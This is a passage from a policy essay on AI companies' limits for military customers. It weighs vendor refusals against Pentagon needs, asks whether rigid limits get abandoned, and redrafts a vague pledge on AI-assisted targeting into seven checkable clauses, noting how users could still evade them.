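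Congress often leaves room for commanders on purpose, so the absence of a legal limit can be deliberate. If a few companies supplied all the best models on similar terms, those terms would work like a law even though no one had voted on them. A company can remove a limit that it set on its own authority, as Google did.

The vendors' side can reply that silence may mean only that Congress hasn't acted. Senators introduced five bills on military AI between March and June 2026, and none had become law by December. Also, a vendor that declines to sell something is not making law.

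If the government has a substitute, a company's refusal does the public little harm, and the company should be as free to refuse as any other supplier. If only one vendor had a capability that troops needed, its refusal would come close to a veto, and the case for compelling it, with compensation, would be much stronger. In 2026 the Pentagon had several substitutes for Claude. A refusal before signing lets commanders plan around it, but a vendor that can switch off a system in mid-mission puts lives at risk. The June memorandum's ban on vendors disabling systems is therefore easier to justify than the designations Anthropic received for refusing.

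A vendor can promise to review a limit when Congress legislates on the same subject. It should not promise that the limit will lapse, because a weak statute would then remove a stronger rule.

### Will a rigid limit simply be abandoned?

Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that AI moves so fast that a new policy can be out of date within half a year. Basumallik and colleagues similarly worry that technical standards in legislation can age quickly and then be hard to adjust. On this view, a rule that can't be adjusted will fail and leave no restriction in place.

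The mine ban treaty is good evidence for the objection. It allows no reservations, so a country that wants mines on one dangerous border has to leave the treaty altogether. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland moved to leave, citing the threat from Russia. But the treaty had lasted more than 25 years by then, and most of its members stayed. Leaving takes six months' notice, and a country at war can't complete its withdrawal until the fighting ends. Members can therefore abandon the limit only openly and slowly, which is better than being able to edit it quietly.

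Flexibility also has a drawback, because every exception can weaken the rule. The Pentagon's 2023 exemption for defending drones shows how an exception can lose the conditions that once justified it. A sensible compromise is to keep the central prohibition rigid and let exceptions expire. The House amendment on surveillance uses another method. The secretary would certify each year that the bans still fit the current risk and recommend changes to Congress, and the bans would stay in force in the meantime.

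### Redrafting a vague pledge

Suppose an AI company publishes this invented but typical pledge:

> We are committed to responsible AI in defense. We will not let our technology harm people, and humans will stay in control of important decisions.

There are at least three easy ways around it:

- The model ranks 80 targets, and an officer approves the whole list in two minutes. The company can say that a missile did the harm and that a human was in control.
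- The company sells the model to a defense contractor whose contract with the military doesn't mention the pledge.
- The company privately tells one customer that protecting troops doesn't count as harm, or edits the page overnight.

A redraft could read as follows.

1. **Prohibition.** "We will not supply our models for choosing people, or any vehicle or building that may contain people, as targets for attack unless a person approves each target." This replaces "harm" with an act that someone can check, and it covers software that only recommends targets.
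2. **Approval.** "An approval counts only if the person has seen the evidence for that target, is free to reject it, and records a reason." A single click on a list of 80 would break this clause.
3. **Coverage.** "These terms bind every customer, reseller and contractor. We will stop selling through any reseller that leaves them out of its contracts."
4. **Exceptions.** "The only standing exception is defense against uncrewed missiles, drones and shells in flight. Any other exception ends within a year, and we will publish its scope and reason within 30 days." The standing exception covers attacks that leave no time for approval.
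5. **Records.** "The customer keeps a tamper-evident log of approvals for five years. Each year a cleared auditor, whom we and the customer choose together, checks 300 at random and publishes the number that broke clause 2."
6. **Changes.** "We will publish the old and new text 90 days before any change takes effect, and two-thirds of our directors must approve it. This clause also applies to changes to itself."
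7. **Existing contracts.** "Every contract contains clauses 1 to 5 in full. They apply until it ends, even if our policy, the customer's policy or the law later permits more."

No clause lets the company switch the model off. This weakens the text, but a shutdown right would conflict directly with the June memorandum, and the company would probably lose the other clauses too.

Users can still get around the new text in several ways. An officer can open the evidence, glance at it and type "valid target" 80 times. The log could record how long each approval took, but a minimum time would be unworkable against a moving target, and a long approval time doesn't prove that the officer considered the evidence. A user could also ask the model to find trucks in an image without mentioning an attack, then choose targets in another program, so the log would contain no approval.

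The company's owners can replace its directors and wait 90 days. The Pentagon can refuse to sign because clause 1 forbids things the law allows, and it can buy a model from a vendor with looser terms. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 supply chain law, the Pentagon might also treat the clause as grounds for designating the company a supply chain risk.

The redraft also does not restrict surveillance or cyberattacks, which the word "harm" might have covered. Each needs its own prohibition, since stretching "target" to include them would make the rule vague again.
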